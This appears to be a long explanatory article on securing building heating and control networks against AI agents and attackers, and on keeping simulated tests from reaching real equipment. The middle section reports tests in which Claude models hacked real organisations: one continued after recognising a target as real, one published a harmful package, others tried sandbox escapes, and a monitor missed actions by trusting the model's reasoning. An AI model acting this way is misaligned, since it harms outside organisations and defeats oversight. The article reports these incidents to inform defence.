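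Attackers have disrupted other kinds of equipment through controllers exposed to the internet. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* describes a 2026 warning about such attacks from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose advice included removing industrial controllers from direct internet exposure. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports that by early August attackers had hit water systems in at least seven US states through internet-facing controllers, and that some operators lost monitoring or control. The attacks did not involve buildings or games, but many building controllers also lack any check on who sends a command.

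### What BACnet Secure Connect adds

BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), a newer version of the protocol, normally connects devices to a central hub using the same kind of encryption that protects websites. Each device holds a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority that the building's owner or installer trusts. The device and the hub check each other's certificates before exchanging messages, so a lobby computer without one can't join the network. Someone who taps the cable can't read the messages or alter them unnoticed.

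A certificate proves which device is connecting, but not who is controlling it. If an attacker takes over a room controller through its web interface, the certificate remains valid and the hub passes on the attacker's messages. An installer might also give the lobby computer a certificate so that it can read temperatures, and BACnet/SC by itself doesn't limit that computer to reading. The hub needs particular protection because it decrypts each message before forwarding it.

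Older controllers can join a BACnet/SC network through a router, but messages on their side of the router are still unprotected. In the Lucerne installation, one of the six sites used BACnet/SC and the other five used BACnet/IP. Marek and colleagues don't report the results separately, so their test can't show how much BACnet/SC helped.

Somebody also has to look after the certificates. If a building has 60 devices and each certificate lasts two years, the average workload is:

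60 devices / 2 years = 30 renewals a year

A device with an expired certificate may drop off the network, so a missed renewal can cause a fault even without an attack. Marek and colleagues note that IT staff are rarely involved when installers set up a building's controls, although secure protocols need IT work such as certificate renewal for as long as the system is in use.

Secure protocol extensions such as BACnet/SC are often left disabled to simplify integration or keep older equipment working, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Where equipment can't use these extensions, CISA recommends sending the old protocol through an encrypted tunnel between two gateways. The tunnel protects messages between the gateways, but a compromised computer behind either one can still send commands.

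### Levels, zones and conduits

Many controllers can't check who is sending a command, so the network has to limit who can reach them. Engineers often start with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries produced, describes the levels as follows. The last column applies them to the office with the lobby guide.

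| Purdue level | Equipment | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | The temperature sensor and heating valve in meeting room 4 |
| 1 | Local controllers | The room's heating controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | A control screen in the boiler room |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The supervisory server |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Staff computers and the lobby computer |

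The agencies place large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. The lobby guide fits this description except when it asks for a warmer room, because that request must go down to level 1.

Many organisations put an intermediate network, also called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4. Computers on the business side connect only to machines in the intermediate network, and only those machines exchange data with the control side. A firewall on each side blocks all other connections. An attacker who takes over a staff computer would still have to get through two firewalls to reach the controllers.

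The levels describe what equipment does, but two systems on the same level may need different protection. A door controller and a heating controller both belong at level 1, yet a mistake with the door could let in a burglar. IEC 62443, a family of international standards for securing industrial control systems, therefore has owners group systems with the same security needs into zones. A conduit is a controlled connection between two zones, and the owner decides which messages it may carry.

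The standard also defines security levels, which are separate from the Purdue levels. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental misuse and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. The owner chooses a target level for each zone and compares it with the level the equipment can achieve. If the heating zone needs protection against deliberate attacks but its controllers accept commands from anyone, the owner has to replace the controllers, strengthen the conduits or accept the remaining risk.

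### Dividing the example office

The office could have four zones: the lobby computer, the staff computers, the heating system, and an intermediate network. Doors and fire alarms should have their own zones, with no conduit from the lobby.

The intermediate network contains three machines. One holds a copy of the meeting-room temperatures. Another runs the command gateway, which shouldn't run on the lobby computer, because that computer would then need access to the supervisory server. The third is a jump host, a well-protected computer that anyone doing remote maintenance must log in to first.

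In the table of permitted flows, the direction is that of the computer opening the connection. Replies can return over the same connection.

| Source | Destination | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory server | Temperature copy | Heating → intermediate | Send temperatures for six meeting rooms |
| Lobby computer | Temperature copy | Lobby → intermediate | Display the temperatures |
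| Lobby computer | Command gateway | Lobby → intermediate | Request a setpoint |
| Command gateway | Supervisory server | Intermediate → heating | Read and change six setpoints |
| Lobby computer | Language-model provider | Lobby → internet | Get the guide's replies |
| Manager's or contractor's computer | Jump host | Office or internet → intermediate | Log in for maintenance |
| Jump host | Supervisory server | Intermediate → heating | Carry out maintenance |

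The firewalls block all other traffic between zones. In a building with 60 heating controllers, 8 door controllers, a supervisory server, and 90 staff computers and printers all on one network, the lobby computer, which runs the game-engine model, can send messages to all 159 devices. After the division, it can reach two machines inside the building, the temperature copy and the command gateway, and one service outside, and its Who-Is requests get no reply from the heating system.

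The guide's virtual machine has no network card, so these restrictions mainly matter if an attacker escapes from it or breaks into the lobby computer another way. The attacker can still send the gateway requests that its rules allow. To get past those rules, the attacker has to break into the gateway's computer through the one service it offers. Even then, the gateway's account on the supervisory server can change only six setpoints. The server should also reject values outside the permitted range, or the attacker could use that account to change a setpoint to 30 °C.

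The owner could reverse the connection between the gateway and the server, so that the server requests approved changes from the gateway every few seconds. The firewall could then block all connections from the gateway into the heating zone, leaving an attacker fewer services to probe. Commands would still enter the zone in the gateway's replies, so allowing only outgoing connections doesn't guarantee that nobody can control the heating from outside.

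### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. An attacker who takes over all the software on the receiving side still cannot send a signal back along the fibre.

Most network programs can't work over such a link unaided, because they rely on the receiver to acknowledge each message. The gateway therefore has a small computer at each end. The sending computer collects temperatures from the supervisory server, acknowledges them itself, and transmits them along the fibre with sequence numbers. The receiving computer checks for errors and places the readings in the temperature copy, where the lobby computer can read them normally.

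The receiving computer can't ask for a lost message again, so the sender may transmit each message several times. If each transmission has an independent 1% chance of being lost and the sender repeats it three times in all, the chance of losing every copy is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Real faults often affect several transmissions in a row, so spacing the transmissions out helps. The display should also show when the last reading arrived. Otherwise, if the link fails and the screen keeps showing 21 °C, the room's temperature will appear steady even if it is changing.

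In this office, a one-way gateway could replace the ordinary connection between the supervisory server and the temperature copy. No command could then travel back over that link, whatever the guide or an attacker did, but neither could the visitor's request for a warmer room. The owner would have to give up that feature, have the guide pass the request to a person, or keep a separate conduit for the command gateway. An attacker could still try to use a separate conduit or the jump host's connection.

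A one-way gateway also transmits false data. If someone has tampered with a sensor, the lobby display shows the wrong temperature, and an operator who trusts it may change the heating by hand in response. Outgoing data can also be sensitive. The 2025 principles warn that measurements such as temperature can reveal patterns of activity, so the owner should send only the six meeting-room temperatures, not a copy of everything on the server.

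### How a divided network gets joined up again

The simplest way to undo the division is to connect a computer to two zones. An installer might give the lobby computer a second network card because the temperature display wasn't working on opening day. Anyone who controls that computer can then reach the heating network without crossing a firewall. The supervisory server may also have one cable to the controllers and another to the office. A contractor's laptop can link two networks if it uses the office Wi-Fi while plugged into a controller.

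Virtual networks, or VLANs, are another common weak point. A VLAN lets one physical switch carry several networks, which is cheaper than buying a switch for each. The switch keeps their traffic apart, but a router can pass messages between them, and an installer may have set the router to let everything through. The lobby computer could then send a command to the heating in room 4, even though the two networks look separate on a diagram. CISA's zero-trust guide warns about misconfigured VLANs and overly permissive access rules.

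A router doesn't normally pass BACnet broadcasts such as Who-Is from one network to another, so installers often add a BACnet broadcast management device to forward them. Some of these devices also let a computer on another network register to receive the broadcasts. This is useful for a supervisory server, but leaving registration open may help an attacker find the controllers. In the Lucerne installation, each site has its own VLAN and a BACnet router as its single point of entry. A single entry point makes traffic easier to control, but the owner still needs rules about which commands may pass through it.

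Contractors need remote access to diagnose faults, but their accounts can bypass carefully designed network divisions. *Hackers Don’t Need Your Passwords. They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026) describes how attackers stole card data belonging to 40 million customers of the US retailer Target in 2013. They used a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical, Target's refrigeration contractor, and the network didn't separate that access from the payment systems. The article says the access was for monitoring, but Fazio said in 2014 that it used the connection only for billing, contracts and project management. The case is therefore evidence of poor network separation rather than of an attack through refrigeration equipment. The same weakness could let an intruder move from an office account to the heating controls.

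A jump host reduces this risk if it's the only way in. The zero-trust guide recommends that it require proof of identity besides the password, record sessions and limit when people can connect. The owner could open the contractor's access for a two-hour repair and close it afterwards. The heating system should also have its own user accounts, because a stolen office password might otherwise work on the supervisory server. The guide also requires emergency access, with documented procedures and close auditing, since an engineer may need to act when the login system has failed.

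A command can leave the lobby and reach the heating system through the facilities manager's cloud account, and this route is harder to spot on a network diagram. The lobby computer and the supplier's equipment both open outgoing connections to the cloud service, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections permits both. Marek and colleagues report that manufacturers increasingly sell cloud products that need remote access to work properly.

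The flow table for the office would prevent this because it doesn't let the lobby computer contact the supplier's cloud service, but attackers could still use the manager's account from somewhere else. The owner should therefore ask the supplier for an account that can read only the six temperatures, and ask whether the equipment accepts setpoint changes from the cloud. If the building doesn't need that function, the supplier should turn it off in the equipment. A firewall usually can't block only the commands, because they travel inside the same encrypted connection as the temperatures.

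Owners also have to notice when a new connection appears. In May and June 2026, Honeywell Technologies surveyed 603 security, risk and operations leaders at critical infrastructure organisations. Help Net Security reports that only 16% continuously monitored more than three-quarters of their building automation systems, and 21% had a complete inventory of what was connected to their networks. Honeywell has a commercial interest in the subject, but an owner without an inventory will struggle to write a complete flow table.

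### What the official guides ask for

The 2025 principles on AI in operational technology advise owners to push data out of the control network without giving the AI system persistent access to that network. If data has to reach a business network, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, intermediate stores where the owner can check what passes through. In the example office, the temperature copy serves as the staging buffer. Any new connection for an AI system, including remote access, should go through the existing intermediate network or jump host.

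The command gateway fits these principles less well, because it needs lasting access to the heating system. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. An owner who follows this strictly would have the guide pass each request to the facilities manager. An exception may be reasonable for minor changes, such as half a degree in a meeting room, because the agencies wrote mainly for critical infrastructure. A manager who had to approve every such request would also tire of it and check them less carefully. The agencies are much firmer about safety, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guide should therefore have no part in controlling fire alarms or smoke ventilation.

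CISA's April 2026 guide, written with four other US departments and agencies, adapts zero trust to operational technology. Under zero trust, a system keeps checking a computer's identity and permissions even if the computer is on the right network. The approach assumes an attacker has already got in. The guide still calls network division one of the most effective protections for control systems, provided owners keep checking that it works. It recommends monitoring the boundaries between zones, where a large number of commands entering the control network may be a sign of poor separation.

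The guide also recommends dividing networks so that each zone can operate by itself. In the office, the controllers should keep the rooms at their scheduled temperatures when the intermediate network fails or when someone disconnects it during an attack. If the heating depends on a cloud service, the owner may hesitate to cut the connection during an attack. The guide warns that isolating equipment without consulting its operators can disrupt important processes.

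CISA doesn't ask owners to apply every office security measure to every controller, because equipment and staff limit what they can do. For messages between controllers, it generally puts verifying the sender and protecting against alteration ahead of secrecy. It also wants data encrypted when it enters or leaves the control network, particularly over an outside company's network. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency added guidance on zero trust for defence systems. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the guidance also applies to critical infrastructure outside defence.

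NIST addressed buildings more directly in August. *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer and Galler, 2026) introduced a one-page-style graphic of immediate steps for owners with limited resources. NIST warns that the risk of attack rises significantly when building controls are connected to company networks and the cloud. A second-hand account from SamSearch, a site for government contractors, lists password management, network division, software updates and incident planning among the steps.

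NIST is also revising its longer guide to operational technology security. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update*, reports that the new version may cover building automation, AI and digital twins in more detail. In August, NIST still expected to publish another draft for comment later in the year, so for now, owners planning a lobby guide have to combine advice from several documents.

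### When a small building can't afford it

A small office may have one caretaker, a heating contractor who visits twice a year, and no IT department. Two firewalls, a jump host and a one-way gateway could cost more than the lobby display they are meant to isolate, and someone would have to maintain them. The April guide acknowledges that even larger organisations may find it too expensive to buy inventory tools that cover every part of a network, or a separate system for testing updates. NIST's *Basic Recommendations For HVAC Cybersecurity* (Galler, 2021) offers simple precautions for small heating and ventilation networks because fully securing a large system can be very complicated.

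Leaving the two systems unconnected is often the cheapest solution. To display six room temperatures, the owner can buy six separate sensors and connect them only to the lobby computer. The heating keeps its own sensors and network, and no cable or account joins the two systems. The readings may differ slightly, and visitors can't change the heating through the guide, but the guide can still tell them whom to call. An attacker could falsify the display without gaining access to the heating valves.

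If the lobby has to use the building's existing sensors, a single firewall that supports separate networks can provide much of the protection. It should block the lobby from the heating network and let the supervisory server send out only the necessary temperatures. The owner should also make sure nobody can reach the controllers directly from the internet and that the contractor's remote access is off between visits. One firewall is a single point of failure, so a mistake in its rules can expose everything. That risk may be acceptable for a small office with ordinary radiators.

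A hobbyist can put the Minecraft server on a separate home network and let it connect only to Home Assistant. This stops an attacker on the game server from contacting the thermostat directly, but Home Assistant will still carry out any command that the game's token permits. The hobbyist therefore also needs a restricted token. If the router can't separate networks, it's safer to leave the heating and door locks out of Home Assistant and let the game control a lamp.

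## How does an action meant for a simulation reach a real system?

Before the lobby guide goes into service, its supplier will probably test it on a simulated heating system. A developer might request 35 °C in meeting room 4 to see how the software responds, and might turn off the command gateway's limits so that the request gets through. Nothing gets warm as long as the heating is simulated. But if the test program is connected to the real supervisory server, the real room will heat up, because the limits that would have blocked the request are off.

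A crossing occurs when an action meant for a simulated system takes effect on a real one. This can happen without an attacker. The agent can work as intended and send a valid command, and the firewall can let it through because the sending computer has permission to contact the server.

### How a crossing happens

The simplest cause is a wrong address. Developers usually make a simulated server accept the same commands as the real one so that they don't have to rewrite the agent when it goes into service. The only difference may be the server address in a settings file. If a developer enters the real server's address to investigate a fault and forgets to change it back, the next test sends its commands to the real building. The agent gets no error message, because the real server replies in the same format.

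A name made up for a simulation can also belong to a real system. Suppose a supplier calls its simulated server "heating-server", and an office uses the same name for its real one. In the supplier's workshop, a program on a laptop looks up the name and connects to the simulation. When a contractor plugs the laptop into the office network, the same program connects to the real heating server, although nobody has changed it.

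A wrong address does little harm if the real server rejects the test program's key. An action meant for a simulation is therefore much more likely to reach a real system when the same key works in both environments. Hobbyists can cause this by accident, because copying a game folder that contains HomeAssistantMC to make a practice world for an agent also copies the address and token for the real house.

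Commands can also arrive late. Some messaging systems, including MQTT, can hold messages for a disconnected device and deliver them when it reconnects. Suppose an engineer unplugs a heating controller so that an agent can practise safely, and the agent sends 40 setpoints to the controller's usual address. When the engineer plugs the controller back in, all 40 may arrive almost at once, and the controller keeps the last one, even if it is 30 °C.

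A digital twin can fall out of step with its building. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn that a live connection can make a twin look current even after its data sources, calibration, layout or authority over equipment have changed. For example, an engineer may reconnect a controller that the twin still shows as disconnected for repairs, and an agent may then use it for practice. A supplier's update could also let a read-only twin send commands without visibly changing the screen.

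### When an operator trusts the model

As in the lobby example, an operator who trusts a false temperature on the model's screen can turn up the real heating. The false temperature may simply be left over from a test. Suppose the facilities manager uses the twin to try out a cold-weather scenario and leaves it on the screen. A colleague sees meeting room 4 at 16 °C and raises its setpoint from 21 °C to 24 °C. The room is really at 22 °C. With the simple controller described earlier, which opens the valve by 25% for each degree of difference, the calculation changes like this:

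before: 25% × (21 − 22) = −25%, so the valve stays closed

after: 25% × (24 − 22) = 50%, so the valve opens halfway

The colleague meant the command for the real heating, and only the temperature came from the simulation, but the effect on the room is the same as in any other crossing. An operator may also make the opposite mistake and believe that a heater is off after turning it off only in the model.

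The twin's screen should therefore mark every simulated value as simulated, rather than rely on a small label in one corner, and should give the time of every live reading. The operator should also check the supervisory server's screen before changing anything. That check won't help if both screens take their data from the same faulty sensor. Singh and colleagues note that drift, false data and a worn sensor can be hard to tell apart without an independent measurement of the real equipment. In a meeting room, an operator can take that measurement with a cheap thermometer.

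People can also hide a model's errors. If the manager corrects the heating by hand every morning, the agent may appear to be doing well in the records. Singh and colleagues list operators' behaviour among the unsolved problems in this kind of testing, and recommend recording when people step in so that reviewers can separate the agent's successes from theirs.

### Three incidents in Anthropic's security tests

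The best-documented cases involve computer networks, not buildings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers.

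Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a software flaw. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how likely an action is to reach a real system when a path exists, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs actually had one.

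Anthropic told the models in their instructions that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Machines in the test environment did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the access until the review. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information. Anthropic ran the models without the filters it adds to its public products, in order to measure what they could do, but the models had received their normal safety training.

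| Model | Runs | How it reached a real organisation | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It put a harmful software package in a public registry, and outside computers installed it | Considered that the internet might be real, decided that it was simulated and continued |
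| Internal research model | 1 | It couldn't reach its fictional target and looked for others | Treated real systems as part of the exercise at first, then recognised one as real and stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considered the most serious damage. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that issued the websites' security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026, but the organisations and the date were both real. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it.

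Anthropic told two of the three organisations about the intrusions on 27 July, and neither had noticed them. It had still not reached the third when it published its account on 30 July. A building owner might also not notice if a command meant for a simulation reached the real building, because the command would look normal in the log.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blaming mostly how people had set up the tests rather than the models' behaviour. It called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable, because such tests often contain realistic details. Only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests before concluding that newer models behave better.

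### What Anthropic changed, and what it found later

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who was concerned that the tests seemed to have no real-time monitoring. Anthropic has since added a program that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

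Outside companies that test unreleased Claude models without the usual filters must follow new rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the testers must confirm this before every test. Before they begin, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also check that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way. The instructions must specify what the model may and may not touch.

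Anthropic revised its judgement in September, after a longer investigation. Its first search had missed some runs, and in August it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside organisation's system in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what models did, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The search found the same four incidents, now counted across seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

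Anthropic now says that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for continuing to pursue the task when this could cause harm. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic investigated its own models. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. In late November 2026, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, though the list may be incomplete.

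Other organisations have had similar problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test and an earlier report of breaches at three AI companies that shared one supplier. It concludes that companies have too little control over the places where they deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The developer who turns off the gateway's limits for a test at the office creates such a place.

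### Why "this is a simulation" doesn't protect a building

An agent that has been told its world is simulated can still reach real systems through an open network connection. Telling it this may also remove a reason for caution, because breaking a simulated heating system harms nobody and may be a useful experiment. If the agent then finds the real supervisory server, it can mistake the server for a realistic part of the simulation.

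Anthropic's replays of the incidents support this. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, and inserted different statements into its reasoning. The model always stopped within the next ten actions after a statement that the internet was real, and never did after a statement that it was simulated.

But the false belief can't explain everything. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a different test, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. Opus 4.7 attacked a target that it knew was real. Anthropic replayed that incident too, and counted how often the model took any action against the real company, including just reading its public pages.

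| What Anthropic added to the replay | Share of replays with any action against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company's web address was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The new rules for testers likewise require boundaries to be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment. In the office, a developer should tell the agent to contact only the six simulated controllers on its list, because that instruction remains correct if a real controller turns up on the network.

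An instruction can still lose its effect. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. A long session in a simulated building could contain hundreds of turns, so instructions, though worth giving, can't replace a firewall rule. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan of the security firm NyxLab, who expects more such incidents and says that controlling AI is increasingly about what authority it has and which actions need approval.

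### Would a better model notice and stop?

Owners may not be able to rely on better models to solve the problem. In July, the research model recognised a real company and stopped without help, but when Anthropic replayed that moment without changing anything, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance, the model would have about a 49% chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might continue indefinitely.

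Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. Even when it recognized that its target might be real, it didn't reliably stop. At one point in the replays, added evidence made the model write that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in around 45%. A message stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

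Newer models behave better in some of these tests. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In a separate test of whether models would try to break out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

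These percentages probably overstate everyday risk, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The environment was also simulated, and the newer models did severe harm only after writing that they thought it was. The results don't show what these models would do in a real building that they had mistaken for a simulation. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations is safe as long as it can always tell the difference, and the incidents show that even capable models can get this wrong.

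A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. The command gateway avoids this problem because it doesn't take the agent's explanations as input.

Giving the agent a proper way to stop seems to help. The research model had started searching the internet after its fictional target shut down automatically. In replays where Anthropic offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the stop command didn't work, and the model made seven more attempts during the run. An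 agent practising on simulated heating should be able to report that the simulator has failed, and someone should check that this function works.

### The same command with physical authority

Some tests use real equipment on purpose. Singh and colleagues examine the steps developers take from simulation to hardware. In software-in-the-loop testing, the software that will go into service runs against a simulated building. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, developers replace part of the simulation with a real device, such as a heating controller. The software can send the same command in both cases, but in the second the command may move physical equipment. The table applies these steps to the office.

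| Step | What is real | Possible effect of a mistaken request for 35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Nothing | A number changes in the computer's memory |
| Software in the loop | The guide's program and the gateway | The request may leave through a real network connection or account |
| Hardware in the loop | Also a controller and valve on a workbench | The valve opens, but no room gets warm |
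| Supervised trial | Also the heating in one room | Meeting room 4 gets hot |

Singh and colleagues give the example of a delayed message in ROS 2, a software framework for robots. The late message may leave a simulation in the wrong state, but with real equipment it can reach a powered motor. At this step, they therefore ask for an explicit command contract and a tested way of stopping. For the heating valve, the contract could specify the permitted range, the units, the maximum age of a command, and what the valve does if the connection fails.

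The network needs to be isolated once the test includes the real gateway, because the agent may then be able to reach a real password or connection, even though the heating is still simulated. When powered equipment is added in the next step, it also needs physical protection that works without the agent's software. Singh and colleagues point out that a software stop command does not provide independent protection if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the other commands.

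Simulated time can cause trouble too. A simulation may run through a whole day in ten seconds. An agent that changes a setpoint every 15 simulated minutes then sends 96 commands in those ten seconds:

96 commands / 10 seconds = 9.6 commands per second

This is normal in the simulation, but a real controller would receive almost ten new setpoints a second. The gateway's limit of one change every 15 minutes would block nearly all of them, as long as the gateway uses its own clock and not the simulation's.

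Singh and colleagues also recommend deliberately sending old and delayed commands, and checking that a system doesn't quietly regain dangerous authority when it recovers from a fault. For instance, if a power cut interrupts a supervised trial, the gateway should restart in simulation mode and wait for someone to turn the real heating back on. Their framework draws on existing research and worked examples. It reports no new experiments and covers many kinds of physical equipment, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen in buildings.

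### Keeping test and live systems apart

Simulated equipment should have names that no real equipment can have. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" for testing, so nobody can register one on the public internet. BACnet devices have identification numbers, and the owner could reserve numbers from 900,000 up for simulated ones. A live gateway would then reject any request for a number in that range, and a test gateway would reject all other requests.

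The two environments also need different keys. Suppose one test session in 100 has the wrong address and one in 100 has the wrong key. If these mistakes were independent, both would happen in only one session in 10,000. But a developer who copies the live settings file makes both mistakes at once, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. Keeping the live key only on the live gateway is safer, because nobody can copy it by accident along with the guide's settings. Test computers should also have their own network, with no route to the heating, so that a firewall blocks the command even if the address and key are both live.

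If a setting is missing or unreadable, the program should connect to the simulator. Only someone on the building's side should be able to switch on live mode, for example with a key switch beside the supervisory server. The agent should have no command to request it. During a supervised trial, live mode could end automatically after two hours. Once the guide is in regular service, its gateway has to stay live, so developers need a second gateway for testing later versions. The operator's screen should show the mode that the gateway reports, because the program that draws the model may have the wrong one.

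Every command needs an expiry time. The gateway's 30-second limit would discard the 40 setpoints that were waiting for the controller, provided they reach the gateway after the delay and carry the time the agent sent them. But if the sender's clock is five minutes fast, a command stays valid for five and a half minutes. The gateway can avoid depending on that clock by issuing a new session number each time a program connects and rejecting commands with an old number. The owner should also turn off message storage for anything that controls equipment, since a queue between the gateway and the controller could still deliver a command late.

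If a digital twin can stop matching the real building, Singh and colleagues suggest suspending its authority when its data looks wrong. For example, the gateway could refuse changes based on the twin if the twin's temperature for a room is more than five minutes old or differs from the controller's by more than 2 °C.

Before each session, a small program separate from the agent should try to contact the real supervisory server, a real heating controller and a site on the internet, both by name and by numerical address. The session should start only if every attempt fails. The program also has to run on every machine that the agent might control. The research model in Anthropic's tests reached the internet through its target machines, so a check from its starting point alone could have missed the open path. The program should also confirm that the simulated heating system is running, so that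 the agent has no reason to look for another heating system.

A check can become outdated as soon as someone plugs in a cable, so the test network's firewall should also monitor for attempts to contact the heating system during the session. If it detects one, it should block the attempt, raise an alarm and end the session without waiting for the agent to decide whether the heating is real.

A hobbyist can do a simpler version in a few minutes. After copying a Minecraft world for an agent to practise in, they should remove HomeAssistantMC and its settings file from the copy, then pull a lever that normally controls a lamp. If the lamp comes on, the copy still has a connection to the house.

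## What limits the damage if a command gets through?

Suppose an attacker's command to heat meeting room 4 to 35 °C gets past the gateway and the firewalls. The room's controller opens the heating valve fully, and the room becomes uncomfortably hot. If the attacker tells the boiler to heat its water far above boiling point, a pipe could burst. An interlock can prevent that. It is a protection in the equipment that blocks a dangerous state regardless of software commands.

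### Protection in the equipment

A boiler's controller might keep the water at 70 °C. A separate high-limit cut-out has its own temperature sensor and sits in the circuit that powers the burner. If the water reaches, say, 100 °C, the cut-out breaks the circuit, and the gas valve closes because it needs power to stay open. A network message can't close the circuit again, and on many boilers the burner stays off until someone presses a reset button.

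If the compressor in an air conditioner or heat pump restarts too soon after stopping, its motor has to work against the pressure left from the last run and may overheat. Manufacturers therefore set a minimum off-time, often a few minutes. Without one, an attacker who switches the cooling on or off every ten seconds would cause 180 starts an hour. A five-minute minimum allows at most 12. The timer gives the best protection when it runs on the compressor's own control board, because an attacker who can reprogram the building's controllers could remove a timer that runs on them.

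A fire-alarm panel can stop ventilation fans from spreading smoke, start smoke extraction and release the magnets that hold fire doors open. If the panel's relay breaks the fan's power circuit directly, the fan stops even if its controller is commanding it to run. Exit doors need to open from the inside without power. A mechanical push bar allows this, and the outside can stay locked. A magnetic lock holds only while it has power. A power cut therefore lets people out, but an attacker who cuts the lock's power also lets burglars in.

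Local controllers also offer some protection, though a weaker kind, if they follow their own schedules when the supervisory server fails. But a controller may keep holding 35 °C if that was the last command it received. The owner should set it to return to its stored schedule after a period without contact, such as an hour.

### BACnet's 16 command priorities

A schedule, a facilities manager and a service technician may all send commands to one fan, as the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains. BACnet therefore gives such an output 16 priority levels, from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest). Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists level 1 for manual life-safety commands, level 2 for automatic ones, level 5 for critical equipment, level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for operators. Most other levels are free for any use.

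The fan follows the highest-priority slot that contains a value. A program releases its command by writing NULL, meaning "no value", to its slot, and the next filled slot takes over. If all 16 are empty, the fan uses a stored default, which is off in this example.

| Event | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 16 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent asks for fresh air | empty | empty | on | on |
| An operator stops the fan | empty | off | on | off |
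| The fire system starts it to clear smoke | on | off | on | on |
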